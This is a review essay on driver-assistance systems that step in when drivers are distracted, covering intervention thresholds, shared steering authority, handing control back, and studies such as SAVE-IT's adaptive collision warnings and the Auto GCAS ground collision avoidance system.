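The threshold rule compares acting now with not acting at all, but the system can usually also wait a fraction of a second and check again. Waiting is valuable because many attentive drivers will have responded by then, and those who haven't are more likely to need help. The system loses nothing by waiting as long as a later intervention would work just as well.

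Both time formulas assume that the driver will keep doing what they are doing now. *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior* instead tries to predict what a distracted driver will do, including when they will look up. Its model assumes the driver wants both to keep the car near the middle of the lane with little steering effort and to make progress on a second task. While looking away, the modelled driver can feel the angle of the wheel but cannot see the car's position. The researchers worked out from recorded driving how much weight people give to each aim, then used those weights to predict gaze and steering together.

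In a test on a public highway, seven people typed digits from a display into a number pad while driving at 80 to 110 km/h. The predictions were more accurate than those of a baseline built from established models of steering and gaze, including at speeds left out of the training data. However, cruise control held the speed steady, so drivers could not slow down while typing, which is one way people normally compensate for distraction.

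### Acting without being asked

All of this assumes that the system may act on its own. In human-centred automation, an approach with roots in aviation, people are responsible for safety and must therefore have final authority over the machine. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires drivers to have their vehicle under control in all circumstances. On a strict reading, a car may warn its driver but may not brake on its own.

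Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this principle cannot hold everywhere. They consider a car ahead that brakes sharply while the driver behind does nothing. A warning prevents the crash only if the system recognises the danger, recognises that the driver is not braking, and gets a response from the driver. Assuming that the system's two judgements fail independently,

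P(warning prevents crash) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver responds)

Automatic braking depends only on the first two conditions, while a warning also depends on the driver responding in time. For illustration, if the first two conditions are met 95% and 99% of the time, and 70% of drivers respond in time, the warning prevents 66% of crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%. Better detection raises both figures, but the warning prevents fewer crashes as long as some drivers fail to respond.

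Inagaki and Sheridan accept that the system will make mistakes. If it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, it will brake needlessly as often as it would have warned needlessly, and needless braking is worse because the car behind may hit the driver's car. They suggest letting the system collect information for as long as possible before it acts. This helps automatic braking but makes warnings less useful, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to react.

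Their argument is strong for imminent crashes but weaker for mild drifts, because it compares how many accidents each kind of help prevents and leaves out the harm done by mistakes. Once that harm, *c*, is included, the better option depends on the situation. A system might reasonably brake unasked to avoid a lorry but only beep when the car drifts towards an empty hard shoulder.

In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, where the machine never made a mistake, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

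If that is right, distraction is a good case for unrequested help, because a distracted driver has usually left something undone. A push on the wheel supplies a missing correction when the driver is looking at a phone, but the same push blocks a deliberate choice when the driver is moving over to give a cyclist more room.

Governments have also used timing to influence how drivers behave. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that Japanese emergency braking systems at the time were meant to soften collisions rather than avoid them, because regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention to the traffic. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on a system that acts for only a few seconds, because it frees up no useful time and they could not step in if it failed. This reasoning applies less well to a system that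 steers during every long glance at a phone, because relying on it does free up time for the driver.

Inagaki proposes that the car first help the driver see the situation, then warn the driver if their behaviour does not fit it, and take control only if the mismatch continues or time is running out.

### Planning when the driver's attention is unknown

The threshold rule needs a value for *p*, which the system must keep revising as the driver steers. The Utrecht University thesis *Shared control lane-keeping assistance with a potentially distracted human in the loop* (2021), by Jokke Mats Jansen, treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which each action affects what happens next and part of the situation is hidden. Here the main hidden part is whether the driver is attentive. The assistant observes the car's position,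 its angle to the lane and the driver's last steering movement, without a camera on the driver.

From these observations the assistant maintains a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state of the car and driver. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that the driver is distracted. The road then bends, and the driver does not turn the wheel. If distracted drivers would do that 90% of the time and attentive ones 10% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

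(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

so the chance of distraction jumps from 30% to 79%.

The assistant chooses its steering by tree search. It picks a possible state from its belief, such as a driver who will stay distracted for two more seconds, and simulates what would follow from a particular steering movement. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times with different states and movements, looking up to 2.5 seconds ahead. Each simulated future scores points for keeping the car centred in the lane and pointing along it. The assistant makes the movement with the best average score, drives for 0.1 seconds, updates its belief and starts again. It adds its own steering to the driver's whenever the simulated futures score better that way, so it needs no separate trigger.

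Jansen tested this in a racing simulator adapted to highway driving at 80 km/h. The driver was a simple program that switched between attention and distraction every one to five seconds and, while distracted, kept repeating its last steering movement. Without help, the program left the lane in every run. The best version of the assistant, which tried gentle steering movements first, completed all 50 runs with each of three driver programs when it simulated 10,000 possible futures per decision.

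By the thesis's own account, the system is far from usable. The best version, which used 7,500 simulated futures, needed 16 to 17 seconds of computing for each 0.1 seconds of driving. The simulation paused while the assistant planned, which is impossible on a real road. The assistant also planned with the same driver program it was tested on, so it had an exact model of its driver's habits, and the simulated driver never learned to rely on it. Although the car mostly stayed within a metre of the lane centre, Jansen thinks it highly likely that lane-keeping systems already on sale would do much better.

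In one set of tests, a version of the assistant that was allowed to steer hard overruled the driver with an extreme movement and then left the lane in ten runs. The driver was attentive in three of them. The assistant tracked the situation using a limited set of possible states, and when none of them matched what happened next, it steered at random. With the more realistic drivers, this happened mostly just after a distracted driver looked up and corrected too sharply. A version limited to gentle steering could not overrule the driver as severely, but it sometimes could not steer hard enough to rescue a distracted driver in a bend.

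### Acting only when the machine's action is better

Another approach evaluates only the person's actions, not their attention. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA) as an alternative to systems that continuously blend human and machine input. IDA passes on the human's action unchanged unless the machine's action is better.

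Which action is better depends on where the person wants to go, so IDA compares the machine's action with the human's under every possible goal. For each goal *g*, it uses Q(s, a | g), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting like an expert afterwards. The comparison scores +1 if the machine's action has the higher value and −1 if the human's does. IDA averages these scores over all the goals and intervenes only if the average is exactly 1, meaning that the machine's action is better whatever the person is trying to do.

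If a driver steers left at a fork in the road, that is a mistake only if the driver wants to go right, so IDA would not intervene. Steering at the barrier between the two roads is worse than IDA's alternative whichever way the driver wants to go, so IDA would intervene. The alternative comes from a diffusion model, which adds random noise to the driver's action and then removes it in steps, using patterns learned from expert demonstrations. The result is close to what an expert might have done.

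McMahan and colleagues tested IDA on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. One of their simulated pilots often repeated its previous action, a little like a distracted driver holding the wheel still. It landed successfully 61% of the time alone, 92% with an always-on assistant and 100% with IDA. A simulated expert pilot landed successfully every time both alone and with IDA, but only 93% of the time with the always-on assistant.

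Eight people then played 90 rounds in each mode without knowing which mode was active.

| Mode | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Always-on assistant | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Players rated their inputs' effect on the spacecraft's path about the same with IDA as when flying alone, and significantly higher than with the always-on assistant. This is encouraging for user autonomy, because IDA greatly improved their results without making them feel they had lost control.

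But players crashed more than twice as often with IDA as with the always-on assistant. Counting successful landings treats a crash and a timeout as equally bad. On a road, arriving late or in the wrong place is far better than crashing, so the always-on assistant might have scored better if crashes had counted for more.

The players were also a poor match for skilled but distracted drivers, because they were presumably paying attention but had not mastered the controls. IDA also has no equivalent of *c*, so it replaces the human's action for the slightest advantage, provided the advantage holds for every goal. In a car, each intervention may startle or annoy the driver, so the system should intervene only when its action is better by some margin.

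McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA will not make a near-perfect pilot worse, and that a very poor pilot using IDA will do at least as well as the machine's own policy would. In practice, this depends on accurate value estimates. They got theirs from an expert program trained in simulation, which gave poor estimates in unfamiliar situations unless they varied the starting positions during training.

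### Waiting until the last moment

Fighter jets provide the best real-world test of waiting to step in. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. It responds the same way whether the pilot has passed out in a hard turn, become disoriented or been distracted, because it does not measure the pilot's attention.

Earlier ground collision systems only warned the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) argued that any further large fall in accidents would require a system that also flew the aircraft out of danger and then returned control. This is Inagaki and Sheridan's argument applied to aircraft. According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the technology worked on a test aircraft in the mid-1980s, but data storage was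 not good enough for operational jets, and the US Air Force did not adopt it until nearly 30 years later.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* sets out three design rules in strict order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, so it stays off if it cannot verify its sensor readings. (Jansen's assistant steered at random in the equivalent situation.) Second, it must not interfere, so it acts only when a collision is imminent. Third, it must avoid the collision. Designers accept that the system will sometimes do nothing when it might have helped, because pilots switch off systems that keep interrupting them, and an unexpected climb can disorient a pilot.

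The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system checks itself for errors, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The FAA VAIL Project puts the safety margin at only a couple of hundred feet, and most pilots would never deliberately fly that close to the ground.

Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, says that Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and is selling it to Israel, so it has an interest in a high count. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no ground collisions for more than eight years after the system was installed. Neither figure shows how often the system acted needlessly,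 but air forces evidently think well of it. The US Air Force has used it since 2014, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to start installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

Auto GCAS can wait without breaking the threshold rule, even though hitting the ground usually kills the pilot. Such a large *H* would normally mean acting at the slightest doubt, but a pull-up still works at the last moment, and waiting reveals who needs help. Suppose that 5% of pilots diving towards the ground are incapacitated, and that 99.9% of the others will pull up before the system has to act. Of those still diving at that point, 98% need rescuing, so the pilot's failure to respond serves as an attention detector.

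Roads offer much less room for this. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has just under a metre on each side, so drivers constantly pass closer to danger than a pilot would choose to. If 30% of attentive drivers have not yet corrected a mild drift when the system has to decide, and 5% of all drivers are too distracted to correct it at all, then only 15% of those still drifting need help, which is below the 20% threshold for a nudge. Evidence about where the driver is looking could raise or lower that figure enough to determine whether the system should nudge.

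Cars also lack an equivalent of the pull-up. A fighter jet has enough thrust to escape by climbing, and slower aircraft, which climb less well, can climb straight ahead or to either side. A car that brakes may be hit from behind, and one that swerves may meet oncoming traffic. Auto GCAS only has to avoid the ground, which stays still and appears on a stored map. A car's system has to predict what other people will do, and the longer it waits for a more certain prediction, the fewer escape maneuvers remain possible.

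## How can it steer or brake and still let the driver overrule it?

A car that corrects a drift may have misread the road, the driver or both, so the driver needs a way to overrule it. How easily the driver can do so depends mostly on how the correction reaches the front wheels.

### Push, mix or replace

One option is the shared steering described earlier, in which a motor pushes on the wheel and the driver can push back. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) calls this direct shared control. It is also known as haptic shared control, because it works through touch. The driver can overpower the motor if its torque (turning force) is capped low enough. One newton-metre of torque feels like about half a kilogram hanging from the rim of a wheel 38 cm across.

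The car can also combine the driver's and the machine's steering commands electronically. With steer-by-wire, no shaft joins the steering wheel to the front wheels. A computer reads both commands, combines the two and sends the result to the wheels. Unless the designer adds feedback, the driver can tell what the machine is doing only from where the car goes.

Finally, the machine can replace the driver's input for a while, as in the Delft simulator. The driver can still overrule it if the car keeps measuring what the driver does with the wheel. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared a replacing design with a pushing one. In the replacing design, the machine steered until the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres, roughly the weight of 100 grams at the rim. The machine's authority then dropped to zero, and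 it returned gradually once the driver had applied less than that for more than a second.

In a simulator experiment by George and colleagues, 24 drivers supervised automation that overtook other vehicles at 50 km/h. In every automated run, it steered towards a motorcyclist unless the driver stepped in. The more the driver's torque conflicted with the machine's, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. In their comments, drivers associated resistance with having less control, and gentle guidance that matched their intentions with having more control. All the participants came from one university and were 23 to 36 years old, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary.

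A threshold of 0.2 newton-metres lets the driver overrule the machine with almost no effort. This suits a driver who is watching the road, but it may suit a distracted one less well. A driver reaching for a phone could exceed the threshold by dragging on the wheel with the other hand, cancelling the help just when it is needed.

Drivers may accept some resistance from the steering wheel. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of touch cues in automated cars, describes an experiment by Tsoi and others in which lane-keeping guidance stayed on while drivers changed lanes. The drivers had to apply more torque to start the change, but they felt comfortable and in control.

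### One drift at four levels of authority

A simple equation describes how a car can blend two steering commands:

u = (1 − a) × driver + a × machine

Here *u* is the command that reaches the front wheels, and *a* is the machine's control authority, from 0 (the driver alone) to 1 (the machine alone).

In the drift example from the previous section, a car is travelling at 70 km/h, one degree off course, with its wheel 0.6 metres from the line. The driver is looking at a phone and holding the steering wheel straight. The machine's target is 4 degrees of steering until the car is parallel to the lane again. The assumed response is half a degree of turn per second for each degree at the steering wheel.

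With an authority of 25%, the front wheels receive 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1 degree of steering. The car turns by half a degree per second, so it needs two seconds to become parallel. Over that time its sideways speed falls steadily from 0.34 metres per second to zero, so it moves 0.34 metres sideways and stays inside the lane with 0.26 metres to spare.

Suppose the driver looks up and wants to keep moving towards the line, perhaps to avoid debris. The driver then has to steer 4 × a / (1 − a) degrees the other way to cancel the machine's steering.

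| Authority | Steering that reaches the wheels | Sideways movement before the car is parallel | Steering needed to cancel the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4° | 0.85 m (crosses the line) | 0.4° |
| 25% | 1.0° | 0.34 m | 1.3° |
| 80% | 3.2° | 0.11 m | 16° |
| 100% | 4.0° | 0.09 m | Impossible |

Raising the authority from 25% to 80% reduces the sideways movement by 23 centimetres but makes the machine's steering 12 times as hard for the driver to cancel. For this drift, 25% is enough. A sharper drift would need more, so it is hard to choose a single fixed level.

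When drivers and a motor push on the same steering wheel, their torques add up, and drivers can increase their share at any moment by pushing harder. The motor's maximum torque is therefore a better guide to the machine's authority than a percentage share of control.

### Raising authority as attention falls

Many designs vary how much control the machine has. Wang and colleagues describe some that switch between preset rules. In these, the driver steers alone when the situation is safe, the machine takes over when it is dangerous, and the two share control in between. Other designs adjust the machine's control along a smooth curve to avoid sudden changes, and some of these curves also take the driver's state into account.

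Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Lateral Control with On-Line Adaptation of the Automation Degree*, use a U-shaped curve. It assumes that drivers need the most help when they are doing very little or are struggling with a hard manoeuvre, and the least in between. The controller calculates a steering torque and multiplies it by a weight between 0.25 and 1. The weight depends on the driver's activity, θ:

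θ = 1 − exp(−(2T)³ × D³)

where *T* is the driver's torque as a share of the most they can apply, and *D* is the driver monitor's score, from 0 (distracted or tired) to 1 (fully attentive). The weight is 0.25 when θ is 0.5, and rises to 1 as θ approaches either 0 or 1.

If *D* is 0, θ is also 0 however hard the driver pushes, so the machine's weight stays at its maximum. In a computer simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, a modelled driver tries to change lanes, but the controller has no information about this plan. For the first five seconds the monitor's score is 0, and the machine prevents the lane change. The score then switches to 1, the weight falls to 0.25, and the driver changes lanes without difficulty.

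Nguyen and colleagues intend the system to behave this way, which makes sense if the driver is inattentive. But if a look over the shoulder triggers the system by mistake, an attentive driver moving out to avoid a stopped car would meet the strongest resistance the system can produce, and pushing harder would not reduce it. If half of the detector's flags are wrong, as in the earlier example, this would not be rare.

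The formula can also work against drivers whom the monitor correctly judges attentive, because it depends on how hard they push but not in which direction. With *D* at 1, the weight is 0.25 when the driver pushes at 44% of their maximum, but 0.97 at 80%. An attentive driver who pushes hard against a wrong correction would therefore make it stronger. A fixed limit on the machine's torque, low enough for any driver to overpower, would protect against both problems.

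### Letting the driver's grip set the level

A system can also let drivers weaken its steering guidance by gripping the wheel harder. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, measured grip with an armband that detected electrical signals from the forearm muscles. When the driver's grip was completely relaxed, the guidance was strong enough to change lanes by itself. It weakened in proportion to the driver's grip strength and reached zero at the driver's maximum grip.

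Eighteen people, 16 of them men, drove a moving simulator at a constant 50 km/h, changing lanes and then changing back on a course marked by pylons. They did this without guidance, with guidance fixed at 25% of full strength, and with the adaptive guidance. In half the runs they also did mental arithmetic, hearing a new number every three seconds and adding it to the one before. Each person drove every combination five times, making 30 runs per person.

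| Measure | No guidance | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from lane centre after first change | 0.430 m | 0.364 m | 0.319 m |
| Distance from lane centre after second change | 0.241 m | 0.215 m | 0.224 m |
| Driver's steering torque | 1.03 Nm | 0.72 Nm | 0.64 Nm |
| Workload rating | 71.4 | 68.1 | 66.2 |
| Preference score | 0.35 | 1.06 | 1.59 |

Guidance clearly improved the first lane change and reduced the driver's effort at the wheel, but it had no significant effect on the second lane change. According to the abstract, adaptive guidance also lowered drivers' workload, though the overall effect of guidance on workload was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

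The experiment is weaker evidence for adapting guidance to the driver than it first appears. Drivers gripped the wheel at only about 7% of their maximum, so the adaptive guidance ran at about 93% of full strength, against 25% for the fixed version. The experiment therefore mostly compared strong guidance with weak guidance. Under adaptive guidance, grip averaged 6.7% of maximum for attentive drivers and 7.1% for distracted ones, so both got nearly the same help. Wang, Suga and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure distraction directly and propose adding eye and head tracking.

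Drivers preferred the strong guidance even when they were attentive, probably because they and the machine were following the same marked course. Their preference is weak evidence of how they would feel if the machine steered them where they did not want to go. Gripping the wheel more tightly would be a natural way to overrule the machine, but a startled driver may do the same, and the machine would then reduce its help in an emergency.

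### A partial correction, then a wait

A system can also check whether the driver is attentive by making a small correction and seeing what the driver does. In control theory, dual control means using one signal both to control something and to learn about it. Saito, Itoh and Inagaki apply this idea to the driver in *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*.

Their system acts when it predicts that the car will leave its lane within one second. It steers just enough to hold the car parallel to the lane marking and half a metre inside it. It then waits 10 seconds for the driver to steer back to the centre, as an attentive driver normally would. If the driver responds, the system classifies the driver as attentive. Otherwise it steers to the centre itself and slows the car at about 1 metre per second squared until it stops. From 100 km/h, that takes about 28 seconds and nearly 400 metres.

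The driver can overrule the system at any time. The steering motor applies at most 3 newton-metres, about the force of a 1.6 kg weight hung from the side of the wheel's rim, which most alert drivers could probably overpower. Drivers can't resist the brakes by force as they can the steering, so pressing the accelerator cancels the braking and returns the car to its set speed.

Saito first developed the scheme for ordinary driving in a thesis at the University of Tsukuba, *車両安全制御とドライバ状態推定の機能を兼備した双対制御論的運転支援の有効性検証* (齊藤, 2015). It describes a March 2014 crash in which a night bus on a Japanese expressway scraped the left guard rail, then the right, and then hit a parked lorry without braking. A passenger had shouted at the driver to wake up, and the on-board recording showed him motionless with his head tilted. Saito argues that the driver's failure to respond to the first two impacts was itself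 evidence that the machine should take over.

The later simulator test used supervised automation and drowsy drivers. Twenty students supervised a car at 100 km/h for an hour after lunch, in a room heated to about 26°C, and the researchers analysed data from 16 of them. The automation normally kept the car centred with up to 0.5 newton-metres of torque, and drivers sent it off course by pulling harder than that, sometimes because a hand had slipped off the wheel. The system made 129 partial corrections and went on to take full control 30 times. The car never left the lane, and in four of the 30 full-control cases it came to a complete stop.

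The scheme was much less successful at identifying the driver's state. Drivers failed to respond 30 times, but observers had rated the driver extremely drowsy, with eyes almost closed or head tipping, in only 12 of those cases. The other 18 were false alarms, though in 11 of them the driver was only one level less drowsy. The system also corrected the steering 33 times while a driver was extremely drowsy, but in 21 of those cases the driver steered back in time, after an average of 4.4 seconds, and passed the test.

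A driver can be close to sleep and still respond to a push. Someone who is texting might feel the push, steer back to the centre and return to the phone. The response shows that the driver can act at that moment, but it doesn't reliably predict whether they will keep watching the road.

The test also comes late, because it starts only when the car drifts. In the nine cases where the system took full control after a driver became extremely drowsy, it did so an average of 6.5 minutes later. The system could also mistake an attentive driver for an unresponsive one if the driver chose to stay near the lane marking for 10 seconds, perhaps to leave room for a wide lorry.

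### Constant guidance or help near the edge

Saito's scheme adds its strong steering only when the car is about to leave the lane. This gives drivers more freedom than guidance that constantly pulls the car towards the centre. In *Haptic Lane-Keeping Assistance for Truck Driving*, Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020) expected drivers to like constant guidance less, and tested this on a real track.

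Fifteen Volvo employees drove a lorry at 85 km/h around a 6.3 km oval. The lorry was 2.5 metres wide and the lane 3.6 metres, which left 0.55 metres on each side. On one lap with each system, the drivers also had to find the largest circle in a set on a tablet and select the column it was in.

All three systems predicted the lorry's position 0.6 seconds ahead. The simplest, called single-bandwidth, applied a steady 1.5 newton-metres of torque whenever it predicted that the lorry would be more than 0.4 metres from the lane centre. The double-bandwidth system started at the same 0.4-metre threshold, but its torque varied with the size of the error, and it kept steering until the lorry was within 0.15 metres of the centre. The continuous system always guided the lorry towards the centre, more gently when it was close.

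| System | Lane departures when distracted | Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 1.02 | – | – |
| Single-bandwidth | 0.33 | −0.13 | 10 |
| Double-bandwidth | 0.33 | 0.30 | 16 |
| Continuous | 0.38 | 0.45 | 19 |

The departure figures are averages for each measured section of the track. All three systems cut departures by more than 60% for distracted drivers, but none reduced them significantly for attentive drivers. This fits the idea of concentrating help on lapses in attention.

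Drivers preferred the continuous system overall. Eight ranked it first, though four ranked it last. They rated it significantly more satisfying than the single-bandwidth system, but not significantly more than the double-bandwidth one. Drivers may therefore object less to help near the lane edge than to help that starts and stops abruptly. Roozendaal and colleagues suggest that the sudden torque may have felt like a false alarm.

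Assistance that stays off until the driver looks away may surprise them if it starts too suddenly. A designer could build up the steering torque over a fraction of a second, or provide weak guidance all the time and strengthen it when the driver's attention lapses.

Constant guidance also limits the driver's autonomy. Seven of the 15 drivers disliked where the continuous system positioned them in the lane, compared with four for the single-bandwidth system. Lorry drivers often prefer to drive slightly off centre, and a system that keeps pulling them back works against a reasonable choice. The drives were short, so these ratings may not hold after hours on the road.

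### Giving control back

A driver takes control by overriding the system, but when the system hands control back, it needs some evidence that the driver is ready. The Delft simulator required the driver to look at the road for 4.5 seconds, and Saito's system requires a steering movement. Neither reliably shows readiness, because a driver can watch the road without understanding the situation, or turn the wheel while looking elsewhere.

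A long wait also keeps control from a driver who has already recovered. To reduce this problem, the system can yield at once to firm steering and wait for more evidence only if the driver does nothing. But firm steering may be a reflex, and the system would then give full control to someone who has just looked up in alarm and jerked the wheel. In Saito's thesis, drivers steered reflexively in response to the system's second correction, and in Jansen's simulations, drivers who had just looked up corrected too sharply.

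The steering wheel must also match the front wheels when the driver takes back control. It always does if the driver and the machine turn the same wheel, but it may not if the machine has disconnected the driver's wheel. In the car that Nguyen and colleagues simulated, the steering wheel turns 16 degrees for every degree at the front wheels. Ignoring tyre slip, that car needs about 4.5 degrees at the steering wheel to follow a bend with a radius of 500 metres. If the driver is holding the wheel straight when the system reconnects it, the car will suddenly stop following the bend. To prevent this, the machine can turn the driver's wheel to the right angle before handing back control, or keep correcting for the difference and phase the correction out.

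A sudden release can cause trouble even when the wheels match. If the motor stops while supplying most of the torque in a bend, a driver with a light hold may let the wheel swing back towards the centre. A gradual release gives the driver time to take up the load. In the earlier example, if the machine's authority falls evenly from 80% to zero over two seconds, it is 40% after one second. The driver then needs 2.7 degrees of steering to cancel the machine's 4 degrees, down from 16.

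Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, compare several ways to return control to the driver, including all at once, at a steady rate, and along an S-shaped curve that starts and ends gently. They model the driver and the machine as two players, each trying to keep the car near a planned path without too much steering effort. During the hand-back, weight shifts from the machine's goal to the driver's. Their own method also monitors the driver's performance and shifts weight back to the machine if the car strays from the path or points the wrong way. In tests on a standard lane-change manoeuvre, it kept the car closer to the path than conventional methods and required less effort from the driver.

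That helps if the driver is struggling to follow the path. But the system can't distinguish a struggling driver from one who leaves the path on purpose because of an obstacle the system has missed. In that case, overruling the system would cause it to keep control. A separate override that always works would solve this.

In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what drivers will do in the first seconds after taking control from a fully automated car. They recorded 41 people making 1,312 takeovers in a simulator, with the car travelling at 100 km/h towards roadworks that blocked its lane. The drivers had been watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book, and they got between 4 and 10 seconds' warning. About 350 of the takeovers ended in a crash, judging by the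 share of collisions that the researchers sampled.

One model simulates a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that are approaching fast, and acts after a delay. It continuously estimates the size of each limitation from the last half-second of driving and predicts the next three seconds. A car could use these predictions to warn the driver or step in again.

The researchers tested the model on 200 takeovers that had ended in a collision and compared it with two simpler methods. One assumed that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction, and the other simulated a driver without these limitations.

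| Warning at least this long before the crash | Adaptive model | Constant speed and direction | Driver without limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 89.5% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| 1 second | 80.5% | 19.5% | 12.0% |
| 2 seconds | 58.5% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

This is a large improvement, but every case in the test ended in a crash, so the test could not measure false alarms. A model that predicted a crash every time would have scored 100%. Before a car could use these predictions to take control again, Sun and colleagues would need to show how often the model wrongly predicts a crash when the driver is coping.

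A driver can still be in danger several seconds after taking over. In one of the crashes, the driver braked to take over about a second after the prompt, then gave no other input for roughly another second. The driver slowed down, began to change lanes and, 9.4 seconds after taking control, hit a car coming from behind. The Delft system waited less than half that long before hand-back. The model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened.

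Drivers using backup automation should usually recover faster, because they were driving only seconds earlier and the system has made only a brief correction. But they may get no warning that control is returning to them, and they may not have seen traffic that appeared while they were looking at their phone.

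## Does help limited to distracted moments make driving safer?

The most direct test would compare crash rates in cars with distraction-triggered assistance and similar cars without it. Crashes are rare, so this would take a lot of driving. Smith and colleagues put the US rate at about two police-reported crashes per million miles. If the assistance prevented a fifth of crashes, researchers would need about 176 million miles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12,000 miles per car per year, that is nearly 15,000 cars in each group for a year.

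The experiments were far smaller. Some staged a danger in a simulator or on a test track and measured how drivers responded. Others put people on real roads, where a crash was very unlikely, and measured how often the system acted and whether drivers tolerated it. SAVE-IT, the US programme that adjusted warnings to the direction of the driver's head, did both. It studied collisions in the simulator because drivers who have just been surprised by one danger expect another, and a simulator makes it practical to surprise each person only once.

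### Earlier warnings for drivers who look away

SAVE-IT's adaptive collision warning changed one number, the time it assumed the driver would need to start braking. The ordinary version always assumed 2.5 seconds. The adaptive version assumed 0.5 seconds while the driver's head faced forward, so attentive drivers had usually dealt with the problem before any warning was due. The assumed time rose to 1.5 seconds when the head turned more than 20 degrees to the side, and to 3.5 seconds if the driver kept looking away for two seconds. For a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 70 km/h, assuming 3.5 seconds instead of 0.5 makes the warning come about 58 metres earlier.

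In a simulator experiment, distracted drivers who got the warning one second earlier than usual braked 0.85 seconds earlier. Two of the ten drivers with normal timing crashed, and none with early timing did, but those numbers are too small to show a difference in crash rates.

The test-track experiment used the working system, including its camera. Each of the 26 drivers followed a towed dummy of a car's rear end, which braked unexpectedly while they were typing a destination into the navigation system. This happened twice per driver. With adaptive warnings, drivers braked 0.9 seconds sooner on average, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 17 metres in that time.

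That figure may somewhat overstate the benefit. Drivers looked up before the alert in 25 of the 52 events, and the researchers analysed only the other 27. The ordinary alert usually came later, so drivers had to keep looking down for longer to be counted in its group. Those drivers may have been the most absorbed in their typing, and so the slowest to brake.

Another simulator evaluation tested all of SAVE-IT's systems together and produced no statistically significant results. Smith and colleagues blame the design, in which people had three ten-minute drives with an unfamiliar system that combined lane warnings, collision warnings and measures against distraction. They are probably right that this made the data noisy. But people who buy a new car also have to get used to several unfamiliar systems at once, so the failure is not only a problem with the method.

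### Fewer needless alerts

On real roads, the adaptive versions gave far fewer alerts. In Indiana, 14 people drove about 120 miles each with collision warnings, half the distance in each mode. The adaptive mode cut alerts from 7.5 to 2.2 per 100 miles, and 10 of the 14 preferred it. Another 14 people drove about 150 miles each with lane warnings. The adaptive mode cut those alerts from 7.8 to 0.4 per 100 miles, and 12 of the 14 preferred it. The other two said they liked getting an alert every time they crossed a line.

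All 28 drivers worked for Delphi, which was developing the system, but none worked on anything related. In Michigan, 12 drivers from the test-track experiment used the collision and lane warnings together over a total of about 2,000 miles. Collision alerts again fell sharply, by 60%, as did lane alerts, by 88%, but the drivers showed no clear preference between modes. Of the 11 who answered, six wanted both modes available, and only two chose the adaptive mode alone.

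These reductions probably overstate what a buyer would notice. The researchers had set the ordinary collision warning to sound earlier than most production systems did, so that drivers would hear some alerts in a short trial. This also meant there were more needless alerts to remove. A parallel European programme, AIDE, started with a far more sensitive combined system, which sounded about 70 times an hour. Adapting its warnings to the driver produced mixed results, and in their book chapter, Smith and colleagues suspect that the extreme baseline was the reason.

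The Michigan team also checked the alerts that the system had withheld. During the adaptive drives, the system gave 23 collision alerts where the ordinary version would have given 71. The adaptive system added five alerts and suppressed 53, and the experimenters judged that none of the suppressed alerts would have been useful. This is good evidence that the system removed the right alerts in everyday traffic, but weak evidence about emergencies, since a thousand or so miles of adaptive driving would contain very few.

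### What attentive drivers might lose

The concern about quieter warnings is that an apparently attentive driver will sometimes need one. In SAVE-IT's simulator, attentive drivers crashed in 10% to 15% of the surprise events, so there was room for warnings to help, but they didn't improve the drivers' response. In an experiment by John Lee and others, warnings did eliminate attentive drivers' collisions, but they were given earlier and at lower speeds. Smith and colleagues list both differences as possible explanations, alongside the blurry projection. If the earlier timing was what helped, delaying warnings for attentive drivers would put them at greater risk, an effect SAVE-IT's experiment was not set up to find.

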